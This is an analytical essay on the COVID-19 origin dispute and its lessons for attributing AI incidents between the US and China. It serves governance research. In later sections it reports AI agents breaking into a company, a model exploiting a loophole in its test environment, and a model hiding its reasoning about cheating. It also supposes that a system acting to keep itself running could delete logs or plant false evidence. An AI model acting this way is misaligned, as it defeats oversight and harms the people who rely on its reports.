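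Trade in medical supplies also continued, because American hospitals needed the goods and Chinese manufacturers wanted to sell them. China exported more than 200 billion masks between March and December 2020, according to its customs service. On 29 March, two days after a phone call between Trump and Xi, the first of a series of flights organised by the US government landed in New York with masks, gowns and gloves from Shanghai. The trade war hindered this trade. The United States had put tariffs on Chinese masks, gloves and thermometers in 2018 and had to suspend some of them.

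People could buy masks or write a paper about treatment without deciding who had caused the pandemic. China was much less willing to share the early patient records and market data, which might have helped answer that question.

### Whether openness pays

If governments hide outbreaks because they fear the consequences, it matters how the world treats a government that reports one. South Africa provided a test in November 2021. Its scientists noticed a variant with dozens of mutations in samples only about two weeks old. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. On 26 November the WHO named it Omicron and classed it as a variant of concern.

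By then Britain had already announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. The European Union and others quickly followed. From 29 November the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region, some of which had reported no Omicron cases. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing. The WHO had advised against them.

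The bans were also poorly targeted. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, which showed that the variant was in Europe before South Africa reported it. The United States did not ban travellers from the Netherlands. Nobody knew where Omicron had first evolved, but South Africa and its neighbours faced bans because South Africa had looked for new variants and reported what it found.

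Governments had only days to decide on the bans, and briefly delaying the variant's arrival could have let more people get booster vaccinations. They meant to protect their own citizens, not to punish anyone. The United States lifted its restrictions on 31 December, but South African hotels still lost much of their summer season. China had treated Mexico similarly in 2009, when it quarantined healthy Mexican travellers because of swine flu.

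The Omicron case shows that honest reporting can hurt a country even when nobody accuses its government of anything. According to Wright, Beijing pressed the WHO in January 2020 not to support travel restrictions on China, so it had this harm in mind. South Africa reported the variant even though its tourist industry had a great deal to lose. Its scientists were used to publishing quickly and had no reason to fear the police.

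## Whether the damage lasted

The WHO ended its emergency declaration for COVID-19 in May 2023, but the dispute over the virus's origin continued. Trade between China and Australia, the country China punished most, recovered within four years. The United States left the WHO, and the number of lawsuits over the pandemic is still growing. Most other governments agreed on new rules for pandemics but haven't finished them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who gets vaccines and medicines.

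### Barley and wine

On 19 April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into the outbreak. Prime Minister Scott Morrison then suggested giving investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. A week after Payne spoke, China's ambassador told an Australian newspaper that Chinese people might wonder why they should drink Australian wine or eat Australian beef. China later imposed heavy duties on Australian goods.

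| Product | Chinese duty | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 80.5 percent | 19 May 2020 | 5 August 2023 |
| Wine | 107.1 to 212.1 percent, later 116.2 to 218.4 percent | 28 November 2020 | 29 March 2024 |

Officially, China imposed both duties on trade grounds. Its commerce ministry said that Australians were selling both products at unfairly low prices and that the Australian government was subsidising barley. This is partly believable for barley, because the ministry had opened that case in November 2018 and had to rule by 19 May 2020. Beijing had also been angry with Australia since 2018, when Australia barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. But the ministry opened the wine case four months after the ambassador's warning. In November 2020, the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the call for an inquiry. The wine duty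 was probably partly a punishment for that call, but China might have imposed the barley duty anyway.

A 2023 Financial Times commentary, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Whether lab leak or animal origin, Covid has seriously damaged global trust*, argues that the punishment backfired by making Australia more hawkish without deterring the United States. Australia did sign the 14-government statement criticising the WHO study in March 2021, while both duties were in force. But the signatories were mostly American allies, and nobody can count the smaller governments that kept quiet after seeing what happened to Australia.

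Australian winemakers lost a market worth more than A$1 billion a year. Barley growers found other buyers, and China kept buying Australian iron ore, which it needed. The duties ended after Australia elected a new government in 2022 and suspended its complaints at the World Trade Organization in return for China reviewing the duties. The two governments reached this arrangement without settling anything about the virus.

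### The lawsuits

Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies on 21 April 2020. Three of its four claims concerned the outbreak itself, including an allegation that the defendants had let the virus spread. The courts rejected those three because American law shields foreign governments from most lawsuits. The fourth claim alleged that China had hoarded masks, gowns and gloves. An appeals court let it proceed because the law does not shield a government's commercial activity, and private companies can hoard goods too.

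On 7 March 2025 Judge Stephen Limbaugh ordered the defendants, none of whom had appeared in court, to pay $24.49 billion. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* explains the sum. An expert hired by Missouri estimated that the hoarding would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051. The judge added $123 million for the extra cost of protective equipment, then tripled the total, as antitrust law allows. The blog calls these calculations "fanciful" because the judge did not try to separate the effect of missing masks from other causes, such as Missouri's own late stay-at-home order. That criticism seems right, since it is hard to believe that anyone can trace tax receipts in 2051 to mask shipments in 2020.

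The court's award to Missouri was for hoarding, and the claims that China caused the pandemic were no longer before the court. The Missouri Attorney General's Office nevertheless says the state's evidence proved that China "caused and exacerbated" the pandemic. The origin dispute was only background in the case. According to Lin (2026) in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, Missouri's evidence included the State Department's report of sick researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

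Missouri will probably never collect much. WTOP's *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the state asked the State Department to notify China formally that it would pursue Chinese government property. But Missouri can seize only property that belongs to the defendants, and most of that is immune unless the defendants used it for the hoarding. The Wuhan institute and its parent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have weaker protection because they are legally separate from the Chinese state. If they do business in the United States, Missouri could try to take any property they have there.

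China's foreign ministry said it did not recognise the ruling, according to Fortune (2025). On 30 April 2025 the city of Wuhan, the institute and the academy sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court. Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* calls their motives "largely political and symbolic". Missouri had presented its case unopposed, and the Chinese plaintiffs could now do the same. In November 2025 another American court awarded Mississippi $25 billion on grounds similar to Missouri's.

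A year later the Wuhan court announced that it had accepted the defamation case. The plaintiffs want an apology and 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). That is more than twice what Missouri won.

China has also stopped ignoring the American case. Wong (2026) reports in the Chiang Rai Times, a news site in Thailand, that Hubei province hired American lawyers. On 31 August 2026 Hubei and the academy asked the federal court to cancel the judgment, arguing that the judge had no jurisdiction and that Missouri had not shown that any defendant broke a contract to ship equipment to the United States. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late. The academy may have decided that its property was in danger.

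The lawsuits could still do wider damage. If Missouri persuaded a court to seize US government bonds held by Beijing, China could retaliate against American property in China, according to the blog. The suits give governments another reason to keep records secret. After two judgments of about $25 billion each, a lawyer advising a government at the start of an outbreak would probably recommend releasing as little as possible.

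### Washington leaves the WHO

In July 2020, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, and Biden cancelled the withdrawal on taking office. Trump ordered a withdrawal again on 20 January 2025, his first day back, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In the order, he complained that the WHO had mishandled the pandemic, had failed to reform, lacked independence from its member states and charged the United States too much.

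The origin dispute was only part of the reason for the US withdrawal from the WHO. Trump objected chiefly to the WHO's deference to Beijing in early 2020, which he would have resented even if everyone had agreed that the virus had a natural origin. His administration also dislikes international organisations. It announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement on the same day in 2025, and from dozens of other bodies a year later. But in the first three years of his first term, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris agreement, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council, and made no move to leave the WHO. He turned against the WHO only when he needed someone to blame for American deaths, so the United States would probably still have been a member in 2025 if there had been no pandemic.

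In January 2025, a year before the US withdrawal became final, the CDC told its staff to stop communicating with the WHO. The withdrawal may also increase the Chinese influence that the US had complained about. In May 2025, as the WHO was cutting staff to cope with the loss of its largest funder, China promised it an extra $500 million over five years.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns, but they give it no such power. The Trump administration's better objection was that they did too little about political influence on the WHO, especially from China, but rejecting them did not fix that. The United States had helped start the amendment process in 2022, when the Biden administration proposed stricter deadlines for governments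 to answer the WHO's offers of help.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the world's first. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, approved it by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Iran and Italy. China voted in favour and the United States took no part. The full assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day.

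Governments cannot yet sign the WHO pandemic agreement, because they postponed the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The annex is meant to be a bargain. If a hospital in Uganda found a dangerous new virus, Uganda would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence through a WHO-coordinated network, and a company in Germany could use them to design a vaccine. In a pandemic, companies that had joined the system would offer the WHO about 20 percent of their output of vaccines, tests and medicines, with at least half of that share free. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to need, so countries like Uganda would not have to wait until richer ones had bought enough.

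The members agree on this exchange in principle but disagree about almost everything that would make it enforceable. Two sources describe the main disputes. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) is a briefing from a German political foundation, and *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) was written for a campaign group sympathetic to developing countries.

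| Question | Many developing countries | The EU and many other rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| When must users accept binding contracts? | Before they get any access | Later or in stages, because strict early contracts could slow research |
| Who keeps samples and data? | The country or region that found the pathogen, under an African proposal | Existing laboratories and databases, with common rules, under an EU proposal |
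| When must a country notify the WHO? | After it has assessed the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen |
| When must companies share products? | In smaller emergencies too | Some want access to these pathogens without promising products |

Each side has a reasonable fear. A company that must sign a contract before it knows whether a virus is useful may get the sequence elsewhere or give up on it. A country that gives away samples first may have nothing left to bargain with. One delegate told Ramakrishnan that without contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes a November 2026 speech in which Pakistan made the same point more diplomatically: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

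The members missed their first deadline in May 2026 and extended it by a year. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a deal, though the Brazilian co-chair reported "considerable progress" on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds are due in January, February and March 2027, before the assembly meets in May. Even a finished annex would not always help, because there may be no vaccine to share. By late September 2026 an Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo had killed 3,924 people, according to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026), and no vaccine was licensed against that strain.

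### Blame or money

Pessimists think the origin dispute left governments less willing to report outbreaks and allow investigations. The Financial Times commentary takes this view, noting that warning systems depend on trust and comparing relations between Washington and Beijing to "a form of diplomatic long Covid". Optimists reply that countries agreed on new rules anyway, and that the remaining obstacles concern money and access.

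The optimists are right about the annex, over which countries have divided largely by wealth. China belongs to the Group for Equity, a negotiating bloc of 33 countries that includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, even though India and China have poor relations. The EU is on the other side, but it has not joined Trump in blaming China for the pandemic. The argument also predates COVID-19. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The scramble for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 revived that grievance, and would have done so wherever the virus had come from.

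China's secrecy may have had some influence on the demand for notification within 24 hours. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the EU worries that a country could identify a dangerous pathogen and not report it because it saw no active risk. Many governments presumably think of January 2020 when they discuss that clause. But they could want faster notification without taking a view on whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory.

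The optimists' case has a large gap, however, because most of the governments that agreed on the treaty had not been fighting over the origin. With the United States absent, China could vote for the text without having to compromise with its main accuser. The vote shows that 124 countries could still cooperate on pandemics after 2020, but it is weak evidence about whether the United States and China could.

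Evidence on reporting is thinner, because nobody can count outbreaks that governments successfully hide. China's record since 2020 is mixed. When it dropped its COVID restrictions in December 2022, it counted so few deaths that the WHO publicly complained, and in January it announced almost 60,000 hospital deaths. But when the WHO asked on 22 November 2023 about a wave of pneumonia among children in northern China, the Chinese authorities provided data the next day. The origin dispute was equally bitter both times, but the 2022 figures would have embarrassed Xi, who had promised to protect people from the virus. The 2023 illnesses had familiar causes, and nobody was to blame for them.

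The pessimists have a stronger case on investigations. China has declared its part of the search for the origin finished, and the White House has declared the lab leak true, so neither government has much reason to help an independent inquiry. Neither set of new rules lets the WHO enter a country uninvited or inspect a laboratory. That limit exists because many governments dislike the idea of foreign inspectors, not because of the origin dispute, and they have not changed it after six years of accusations.

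## What COVID-19 is said to predict for AI

Within months of the outbreak, people who worry about advanced AI began drawing mostly gloomy lessons from COVID-19. Nearly all of these writers ask whether governments are competent enough to act on a warning, and very few ask whether rival governments would share evidence about a danger that either might have caused. A government can be competent and still withhold evidence. China controlled its outbreak in 2020 and 2021 far better than the United States did, but it withheld the records of its first patients.

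### Governments that ignore warnings

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made one of the earliest comparisons in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. Krakovna used a definition in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find the prospect of a slow takeoff reassuring because it should leave time to learn from small failures, notice warnings and agree that there is a problem.

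Krakovna replied that governments had the same advantages before COVID-19 and wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but did not adapt those lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month's notice to buy protective equipment and prepare tests, but most did neither. In March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". In a later review Krakovna was slightly more hopeful, because governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron. Perhaps institutions improve with practice, at least when a new danger is similar to the last one.

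Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, made a harsher argument in 2022 about "warning shots". These are disasters small enough to survive but frightening enough to change policy. In early 2021 Soares had urged fellow campaigners to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He argued that if governments would not ban gain-of-function research on viruses after a pandemic that might have started in a laboratory, they would never restrain AI. The virus research employs few people and makes little money, whereas AI has enormous companies behind it and its dangers are harder to picture.

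Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also expect people to use a disaster to justify what they already wanted. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI system's help, AI companies might say they must hurry to build a better system for defence. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Similarly, in 2020 the American and Chinese governments made the virus part of an existing dispute.

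The failure to ban gain-of-function research is weaker evidence of incompetence than Soares suggests, because governments disagreed about the cause of the pandemic. Someone who thinks the virus came from a market has less reason to restrict laboratories. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that even a small chance of a laboratory origin justifies a ban, since the research has produced so little of value. That is a good argument for a ban, but it doesn't show that officials who rejected one were incapable of acting on a clearer warning. Soares and Yudkowsky also note that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for the research. By then the White House was treating the lab leak as fact.

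Some people still want to campaign for a ban on gain-of-function virus research. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* argues that such a campaign would teach activists which methods work, and that their mistakes would do less damage than they would in AI policy.

### One case among several

Readers of Soares's post objected that COVID-19 is only one case, and that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one. They listed some successes. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and most of the world's chemical weapons are gone. Governments and companies fixed the Y2K bug in their computers before the year 2000. Publicly funded astronomers track dangerous asteroids. After the Cold War, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union.

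Other readers pointed out that it is easy to ban things that nobody much wants. Chemical weapons are not very useful against a well-equipped army, and manufacturers had substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, and could pressure their allies. AI, by contrast, is profitable, and the United States and China both want more of it. This is a strong reason to doubt that governments would agree to stop building powerful AI. It matters less in an emergency, because a system that has escaped its owner's control no longer makes its owner money.

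Krakovna's critics argued instead that the pandemic was a poor match for slow progress in AI. Most governments took roughly two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. One of the critics' arguments was that this delay was too long for a virus but might be short enough if AI becomes dangerous over several years. That argument does not apply to an AI incident that unfolds within hours.

### Groundwork before a crisis

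*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States and China will not accept binding rules on AI while each sees it as the key to national power. In its view, a crisis could change that, but only if people had already prepared the institutions, draft agreements and contacts between experts. The paper compares three earlier crises.

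| Crisis | Groundwork | Was the source clear? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Yes, bad American mortgages | Stricter rules on bank capital and a new international board to watch for risks |
| WannaCry, malicious software that locked files for ransom, 2017 | A new British cyber security centre and informal contacts between experts | Not at first, though investigators later blamed a group linked to North Korea | Reforms in Britain, few international rules |
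| COVID-19 | The WHO, with no power to enforce anything | No | Mostly separate national responses |

Three cases can't show that groundwork made the difference, and COVID-19 doesn't fit that explanation well. The WHO had existed since 1948, and its members had rewritten the International Health Regulations after SARS to prepare for such an outbreak. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that the WHO was too weak. But the committee that wrote the new banking rules had no power to impose them either, and most large economies adopted them anyway. Two other differences they mention look more important. In 2008, everyone understood how the losses were spreading, and every major economy was suffering at once.

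The paper also briefly mentions disputed origins, in a list of three kinds of crisis that are unlikely to produce good rules: those with "contested origins", those in which people distrust the experts for political reasons, and those in which governments can blame someone in particular. COVID-19 was all three, so it cannot show which of these features made good rules less likely.

Two Chinese-American discussions come closer to explaining how an unclear origin would do harm. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that "this ambiguity itself could become destabilising." A commentary on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, says that where trust is low, people assume the worst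 about whatever is unclear. It is mainly about faked videos, but the same would be true of an unexplained cyberattack.

### The argument from origin disputes

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Based on what happened with COVID-19, it would go like this:

1. When the rivals need each other's help, nobody can show where the danger came from.
2. One government holds most of the evidence.
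3. That government expects openness to cost it more than silence.
4. The other government gains by accusing it.
5. Neither can check what the other says.

The government with the evidence therefore withholds it, its rival becomes more suspicious, and they fail to contain the danger together.

The last step also assumes that the withheld evidence would have helped contain the danger. In 2020, much of it would not have. Drug companies needed the genome to design vaccines, but not the medical files of the first patients. With an AI system, evidence needed for containment is harder to separate from evidence of origin, because a log that shows how the system gets into computers may also show who was running it.

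WannaCry is an encouraging exception. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but a security researcher stopped it from spreading that evening by buying an internet domain name, long before any government had formally blamed anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that an accident calls for something like a circuit breaker, while a system that is deliberately resisting human control calls for escalating measures. Responders would therefore need to know how the system was behaving, but might be able to stop it without knowing which country it came from.

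### Would anyone know whose system it was?

In 2020 everyone knew the outbreak had been found in Wuhan, and the dispute was about how it began there. After an AI incident, even the country of origin could be in doubt for the first few hours. When AI agents broke into an American company in July 2026, the company did not know who or what had attacked it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

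*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that confident attribution may become impossible. That is probably too pessimistic, because software leaves more traces than a virus does. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, can leave a record of every message it sent and every program it used. If it copied itself onto other people's computers, its files would still be there, and any government could compare them with known models. The equivalent evidence for SARS-CoV-2 would be a close ancestor of the virus, which nobody has found.

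But identifying the model would not identify the person using it. Many developers publish their models' files for anyone to download, and some of the best of these models are Chinese. Americans use them too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the victim of the July breach used a Chinese model to defend itself. Finding a Chinese model on an attacker's computer would therefore be very weak evidence that Beijing was responsible. An agent that stayed on its owner's servers and sent out commands would leave no model files behind.

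Records of an AI incident may also be poor. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what investigators would need after an attack on an AI agent. They warn that records from several machines can conflict, partly because the machines' clocks show different times. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it doesn't specify which of an agent's actions to record, and companies could delete the earliest logs of a slow attack before it ends. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

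Even good records may not explain why an AI system acted as it did. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. After a serious incident, a developer might honestly say it doesn't know the cause, and a suspicious government might treat that answer as evasive.

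### Who would hold the evidence

China held almost all the evidence about the first COVID-19 patients. Evidence about an AI incident would be more scattered, so an accused government could not hide all of it. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the agent's activity logs, documents about the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The developer and the companies that provided the tools would each have some of this, and the victims would have records of what happened on their own networks.

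The early evidence about COVID-19 was in China, where the first known patients were treated, but after an AI incident the accuser's side would sometimes have the best evidence. According to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, the American company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a cyberattack campaign.

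However, much of the evidence would belong to private companies, which may not share it even with their own government. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that AI companies may not report the incidents they discover. The law often doesn't require them to. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, usually require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's files counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. By contrast, the International Health Regulations require governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

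Gomez and colleagues add that no single organisation may see both the cause and the harm. A developer might notice that someone had stolen a model but never learn what the thief did with it, while a hospital under attack would see the damage without knowing the cause. In the first hours, Washington might be unable to give Beijing a truthful answer because no company had told it anything. Something similar happened in January 2020, when officials in Wuhan withheld bad news from Beijing.

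### Secrets and blame

Openness would probably be riskier in an AI incident than it was in the pandemic. Hospital records from Wuhan could embarrass the Chinese government, but a competitor couldn't use them to build anything. A model's files are very valuable and easy to copy, and its logs could show other attackers how to get in. If the system was military, its owner might not even admit it existed. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' files and training methods. American companies would presumably object too.

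Two things could make an admission easier. The first is having someone else to blame. China became much more open about SARS once its leaders had officials to blame, and a government could blame a reckless AI developer just as easily. The second is an agreement in advance not to use investigations to assign blame, as governments have for air accidents. That approach may not fully carry over to AI, because crash investigators can usually find out what went wrong with an aircraft, while AI companies often retrain a misbehaving model without ever finding the cause, as Soares and Yudkowsky point out.

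Being the source of a danger is not always shameful. China never disputed that the 1957 flu pandemic began there, according to Think Global Health, a website run by an American think tank. But people have always caught flu, and they would be less forgiving of an AI system that somebody chose to build.

The reward for accusing the other side is harder to predict, because the roles could be reversed. The United States has the most advanced models, so a runaway system might well be American. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. After the July breach, state-led accounts on Weibo spread the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* cautions that Beijing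 did not necessarily order this, and describes a state-directed outlet's report as neutral and technical. This reaction was gloating at most, and far milder than the US Army story of 2020.

Chinese developers have similar problems. Thorbecke mentions that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a loophole in its closed test environment. Each government therefore has reason to think the next incident could come from its own developers, which should make both more careful about accusing the other. But that restraint might not last if many people died, just as Trump's praise for China in 2020 did not last as the death toll rose.

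### Evidence that nobody trusts

Neither government could easily check the other's claims, because whoever holds the logs can edit them. A developer could make this harder by regularly sending a digital fingerprint of its logs to an outside body, which would reveal any later changes without revealing the contents. But it would have to start before the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues argue more generally that companies must prepare for an investigation while they are building and running a system. They also warn that attackers may target the reporting system itself.

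Investigators of an AI incident would have one great advantage over those who went to Wuhan, because they could run a copy of the model with the same instructions and see whether it did the same thing again. But this requires the kind of access that the model's owners are least willing to give.

Unlike a virus, the AI system might also mislead investigators. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators would want to read it. But Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat led it to hide its bad behaviour. A more capable system acting to keep itself running might delete its logs or plant evidence that pointed to another country.

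### Hours instead of weeks

The accusations of 2020 took about two months to build. In an AI crisis, leaders might have only hours to decide whether they were under attack, while a proper investigation could take weeks. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a minor clash could turn into a major war without passing through the usual stages, partly because governments do not know what others would treat as an act of war. For example, a government might bomb or hack the data centre it thought was running the attack. RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed a similar crisis with people playing senior US officials.

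A shared threat that moves this fast might also help the two countries cooperate, because leaders would have less time to build a case against each other and more reason to stop the damage. But they would have to rely on existing contacts and procedures, because they could not spend six months negotiating the terms of a visit, as the WHO and China did in 2020.

### What a refusal would prove

Suppose an AI system attacks American power companies, and US officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China launched it on purpose. This figure is invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real one. The officials ask Beijing for the system's logs, and Beijing refuses. How much should the refusal raise their estimate?

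The answer depends on how often innocent governments refuse such requests. Imagine 100 incidents like this one, of which 20 are deliberate attacks and 80 are not. If guilty governments refuse 95 percent of the time, they account for 19 refusals. If innocent governments refuse 75 percent of the time, because they are protecting secrets or fear the blame, they account for another 60. Only 19 of the 79 refusals then come from guilty governments:

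0.95 × 0.20 ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 24 percent

The refusal raises the probability of an attack only from 20 to 24 percent. But if innocent governments refuse 20 percent of the time, they account for 16 refusals. Guilty governments then account for 19 of the 35 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability to 54 percent.

| Guilty governments refuse | Innocent governments refuse | Chance of an attack after a refusal | Chance of an attack after sharing |
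|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 24% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% | 54% | 2% |
| 50%, and the rest send forged logs | 20% | 38% | 14% |

China's secrecy about COVID-19 fits the first row. China had also withheld information about SARS and H7N9, so its refusals in 2021 were poor evidence of anything worse than secrecy. American intelligence agencies seem to have understood this. According to Think Global Health, they were confident in 2021 that the virus was not a biological weapon, even without the missing information. GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab leak fiasco* likewise says that Beijing had plenty of reasons to lie that were unrelated to a biological attack.

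Officials in an AI crisis may be less careful. If they assume that an innocent government would have nothing to hide, they will interpret a refusal using the second row when the first row applies. They will then think an attack is more likely than not, when the true chance is about one in four.

A habit of sharing would make a refusal more informative and let more innocent governments clear themselves. Of the 80 innocent governments, only 20 hand over their logs in the first row, compared with 64 in the second. The habit has to exist before the crisis, because officials can only judge a refusal by the other government's past behavior, and a promise made on the day of the attack would not help them much.

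With this habit, however, the 16 innocent governments that still refuse, perhaps because the system was a secret military one, look guilty. If the United States would retaliate whenever it thought an attack more likely than not, those 16 would be in danger, whereas in the first row a refusal alone would not have triggered retaliation against anyone. Sharing would therefore be safer if governments agreed to ask for little. They might exchange the times of the attack, the network addresses involved and the commands the system sent, but not the model itself. An innocent government would then seldom have a good reason to refuse.

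Forgery also weakens the habit. In the last row of the table, half of the guilty governments send false logs, so even a government that shares its logs remains under some suspicion.

The United States and China have little practice at sharing evidence about AI incidents. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed on their incident channel. Thorbecke would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly, since regulators may not keep up with the technology. Experts can build trust by talking, but officials would learn more about how often the other side refuses requests if they asked for actual logs. They could start most easily with minor cases in which neither government is a suspect, such as criminals using a stolen model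 to rob banks in both countries.

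## When the origin of an AI incident was unclear

In spring 2025 RAND asked 50 people how the United States should respond to a hypothetical deadly cyberattack that nobody could trace. A year later an AI agent of unknown origin broke into an American company. Nobody in Beijing had to decide what to admit in either case, so we can learn more from them about the American side of a future crisis than about the Chinese side.

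### RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One group was all officials, while nine of the 12 people in another were junior analysts.

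The players first learned of an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

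Before they knew who was behind the attack, all four groups discussed who it might be and whether China was involved. What they wanted to do depended on the answer.

| If the attacker was | The players wanted | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | To treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desired member |
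| A rogue AI | Rapid joint work to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought the United States would have to choose between rushing forces towards the Taiwan Strait and asking Beijing to help clean up infected networks. Uncertainty about an incident's origin is most dangerous in this situation. If the US government blamed China for something a rogue AI had done, it would lose the partner it most needed and might start a war.

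The choice may be less stark than the players thought. In 2020 the US and Chinese governments accused each other of causing the pandemic while Chinese factories kept supplying American hospitals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because they were enemies. Engineers could exchange the addresses of infected machines during a military standoff if their governments let them.

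The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government could correct them. If Washington asks China for help and then discovers that China was the attacker, it has lost time and perhaps revealed some of its weaknesses. If it mobilises first and then discovers that a rogue AI was responsible, it has to persuade a frightened rival to trust it. This is a reason to ask first, unless the lost time would let China take Taiwan.

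But uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made the players favour more aggressive responses. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos, whoever had caused it. A government may therefore act before it knows who attacked it.

The players did identify some "no-regret" actions that would be right whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
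- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These measures are sensible, though the military ones might alarm Beijing, which could not be sure they were defensive. A call to Beijing is missing from the list. American officials could have asked whether Chinese systems were under attack too. If China was innocent, the answer would have helped both countries. If it was guilty, it might have lied, but other governments could have compared the answer with what they saw on their own networks.

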